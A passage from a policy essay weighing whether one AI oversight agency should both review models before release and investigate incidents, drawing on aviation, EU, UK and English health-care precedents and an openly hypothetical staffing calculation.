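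The arrangement has become less clearly voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, argued that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company has good reason to treat a department's advice as an order if the department can also force it to withdraw a model.

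The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests models before and after release. It depends on companies for early access and cannot stop a release. Arnold and Llerena describe it as a source of trusted expertise for American policymakers. Because it has no power to punish, it looks more like an adviser than a regulator. It also lacks the statutory powers of British accident investigators, so it would need new powers to investigate a company that refused to cooperate.

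The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the regulator that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines. EU law does not require it to approve each model before release, but companies that have signed the EU's code of practice normally send it a safety report by the time a high-risk model goes on the market.

GovAI notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules did not require an independent external investigation or require the company to share its lessons with other developers. The AI Office could examine the incident itself, but it could also penalise the employer of any engineer who talked to it. Aviation separated investigation from enforcement because of the same problem.

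### One agency with both roles

An agency that both reviewed models before deployment and investigated incidents could use what it learned from each job in the other. Reviewers would learn how each company tested its models and who made the decisions, so investigators would know where to look when something failed. METR's inquiry benefited from this kind of experience. Investigators could also pass what they learned directly to the people reviewing the next model.

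But after an incident involving a reviewed model, an independent investigator would want to see the review early on and ask what the reviewers had tested, what they had left out and whether the developer had followed their advice. In a combined agency, the investigators would have to ask their own colleagues. Publishing each review before the model's release would help, because the agency could not later claim to have given a different opinion. It could also appoint an outsider to lead any inquiry into a model it had reviewed.

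Evidence would be harder to manage. Developers might withhold documents from a voluntary review, but this matters less if the agency could subpoena the same documents after an incident. Information passing from investigators to reviewers is a bigger problem. Suppose an engineer told investigators in confidence that the company routinely cut short its safety tests. The agency's reviewers could hardly ignore this when they assessed the company's next model, but acting on it would mean using protected testimony to penalize the company commercially.

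The agency would best protect its independence if its reviews listed unanswered questions, as the NTSB did with the 737 MAX, rather than declaring a model safe. An agency with the power to order changes, as in Ortega's proposal, could not protect itself this way because it would be responsible for the decision as well as the advice. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has both advisory and investigative duties without that power, but it has not yet had a clear case of reviewing its own advice.

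### Two agencies

Congress could create a version of this design by passing Warner's and Markey's bills together. The NSA would examine models before release, and Markey's board would investigate serious failures, including any the NSA had missed. The board would have no earlier opinion of the model to defend, and its power to study gaps in federal oversight would let it criticise the NSA.

The board would need access to the reviewers' work, though. Some of the NSA's tests would be classified, and without a legal right to see them, the board would know what the model did but not what the government had known beforehand. The law could let investigators see information from reviews without letting reviewers see witness statements, as Britain plans to do for driverless cars.

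The bodies would also have to be separate in practice. Markey's board would coordinate with the commerce secretary, whose department already tests models and can restrict them. If an inquiry found the department had missed a danger, the board would need to be able to publish that finding without the secretary's agreement.

Two agencies would compete for the same experts, and people would move between them. A reviewer who joined the investigator would have a conflict of interest over any model they had reviewed, so a ban on investigating those models would still be necessary. The reviewers might also ignore what the investigator learned. Congress could deal with this by requiring them to publish a reply to each recommendation, as the Secretary of Transportation already must for NTSB recommendations.

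### One agency with separate branches

England has a similar arrangement for health care. Parliament created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body in the Health and Care Act 2022, and it began work in October 2023. Its investigations do not assign blame, and the law restricts the disclosure of what people tell it. A separate body, the Care Quality Commission, registers, inspects and rates hospitals and care homes, and can prosecute them.

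In 2025 Penny Dash, who reviewed England's patient-safety organisations for the government, recommended moving the investigator into the commission as a distinct branch. Her review had found that many organisations were producing a large number of recommendations. A merger could make it easier for inspectors to act on what investigators learned, and could save some administrative costs. The government accepted the recommendation.

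The commission's own work may be part of what went wrong. If patients die at a hospital that inspectors had rated "good", the investigators should ask why the inspectors noticed nothing. As a branch of the commission, they would be questioning their own employer. A nurse who had made a mistake would also have to trust the investigators not to share the statement with colleagues at the commission who could take action against the hospital. The law could keep its restrictions on disclosure after the move, but witnesses would still have to believe that they would be followed.

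The merger was still a plan in 2026, and it requires new legislation because an Act of Parliament set up the investigator as a separate body. The plan is evidence that a government finds the design attractive, but not that the design works. The experience of other bodies is mixed. Britain's transport investigators have a good reputation although they sit inside a government department, but the Cyber Safety Review Board's connection to CISA made companies nervous.

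An AI agency could give its two branches substantial independence from each other. The head of investigations could have a fixed term, a protected budget and the legal right to publish without approval from the head of the agency. The branches could keep separate files, with protected testimony held only by the investigators. Witnesses would also have less to fear from the reviewing branch than from the English commission if the branch could only give advice. But the more of these protections the law included, the closer the agency would come to being two separate agencies with shared offices and administration.

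### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They show how often each choice would lead to self-review and how much staff time it would take.

Suppose five developers each release four models a year, 20 in total, and five serious incidents occur each year. Each incident involves one released model, and every model is equally likely to be the one. The agency has 12 experts who each work 44 weeks a year, which gives it 528 expert-weeks. A pre-release review takes four experts three weeks (12 expert-weeks), and an investigation takes four experts 12 weeks (48 expert-weeks).

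| What the agency does before release | Models reviewed | Investigations involving self-review | Expert-weeks on reviews and investigations | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every model | 20 | 5 of 5 | 480 | 91% |
| Reviews a quarter, chosen at random | 5 | 1.25 of 5 on average | 300 | 57% |
| Publishes only general advice | 0 | 0 of 5 | 240, plus time spent on the advice | at least 45% |

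Self-review would not be rare even if the agency reviewed only a quarter of the models. If it chose them at random and there were five independent incidents a year, the chance that at least one involved a reviewed model would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 percent. But the agency would probably review the models that worried it most, and the better it chose, the more often it would have to investigate its own advice. If the reviewed models were three times as likely as the others to have a serious incident, they would account for half of all incidents, or 2.5 investigations a year.

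The zero for general advice counts only reviews of a named model. Any of the five incidents could still show that the agency's published guidance was wrong. But that guidance would apply to every developer, and no expert would have told a particular company that its product looked acceptable.

Recusal would keep the reviewers of a model out of any investigation of it. For a single investigation, four experts would step aside and eight would remain, enough for two teams. But if two investigations ran at once, each model's reviewers might end up investigating the other model. Each team would then know that the colleagues whose work it was criticising were writing a report on its own.

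A stricter rule would leave far fewer experts free to investigate. Successive models from one developer often have a lot in common, so the agency might exclude anyone who had reviewed any of that developer's models during the year. If the agency reviewed every model and picked each team at random, an expert would have a two-thirds chance of missing any one review and about a 20 percent chance of missing all four. On average, only 2.4 of the 12 experts would be available, too few for a team. Assigning the same four experts to all of a developer's models would leave eight free, but those four would work with the same company for years.

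Separate branches would avoid the daily arguments about recusal, but they would use staff less flexibly. With six experts on each side, the investigators could staff only one team of four at a time, and that team could not finish four investigations in a year. The agency's backlog would grow even though the investigators' total of 264 expert-weeks looks sufficient for five investigations. Two agencies with six experts each would have the same problem and could not lend each other staff in an emergency.

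An agency with 30 experts would mostly avoid these difficulties. The example is therefore better evidence of how large an agency needs to be before it takes on both roles than of whether the roles are compatible.

### Where the comparison with transport breaks down

Aviation and AI both have a small number of major developers, and Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners. But an air crash investigation can also draw on the airline, the engine maker, the pilots' union and the air traffic controllers, who have different interests and can check one another's accounts. An AI developer often trains, tests, runs and monitors a model itself, so an investigator would have fewer independent witnesses. It would also depend more on staying on reasonable terms with the developer, whose next model it might be reviewing.

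Developers also release models much faster than manufacturers certify aircraft. Warner's bill allows three weeks for examining a model. The reviews in the worked example would take about 480 hours each, less than one percent of the time the FAA spent returning the 737 MAX to service. The MAX review was unusually thorough, but it concerned changes to a single aircraft whose main faults investigators had already identified. Reviewers who have three weeks to examine a new and more general system should claim much less.

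One answer is to review companies periodically rather than each model just before its launch. Arnold and Llerena cite evaluators such as METR, who argue that periodic reports avoid an incentive to rush assessments before a release. Such a review could cover how a company tests its models and limits what AI agents can do inside the company. It would be more general than an opinion on one model, so the agency would have less to defend after a failure. But if the agency reviewed all five developers this way, every investigation would involve a company whose safety practices it had already assessed.

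The shortage of experts makes strict separation harder than it is in transport. Arnold and Llerena expect governments, which lack the staff to assess the most capable models, to rely to some extent on outside auditors. Many people who can investigate a misbehaving model learned how by testing models for the companies that make them. Excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer might leave the investigator independent but unable to understand the evidence.

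Developers can also change an AI model after release by retraining it, altering its instructions or removing a safeguard, so the version that fails may not be the version the agency reviewed. Reviewers could then blame a later change, whether or not it caused the failure. Driver-assistance software can also change after release, but AI developers can give even an unchanged model new tools that let it do things nobody tested.

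GovAI's recommendation on preserving data would help an outsider determine whether the reviewers missed a fault or the developer introduced it later. If developers had to keep the reviewed version of a model and a record of later changes, the outsider could repeat the original tests. Unlike an air accident investigator with a destroyed aircraft, an AI investigator can run the model again, unless the developer has deleted it or, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, made it inaccessible.

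A review tied to public release, such as one held 21 days before launch, would have missed that model because OpenAI never intended to release it. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments need to know more about the models companies use internally, which are often more capable than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards. An agency that advised on those models would have to start while the developer was still training or testing them, when the design was changing from week to week and the agency's advice could become part of it.
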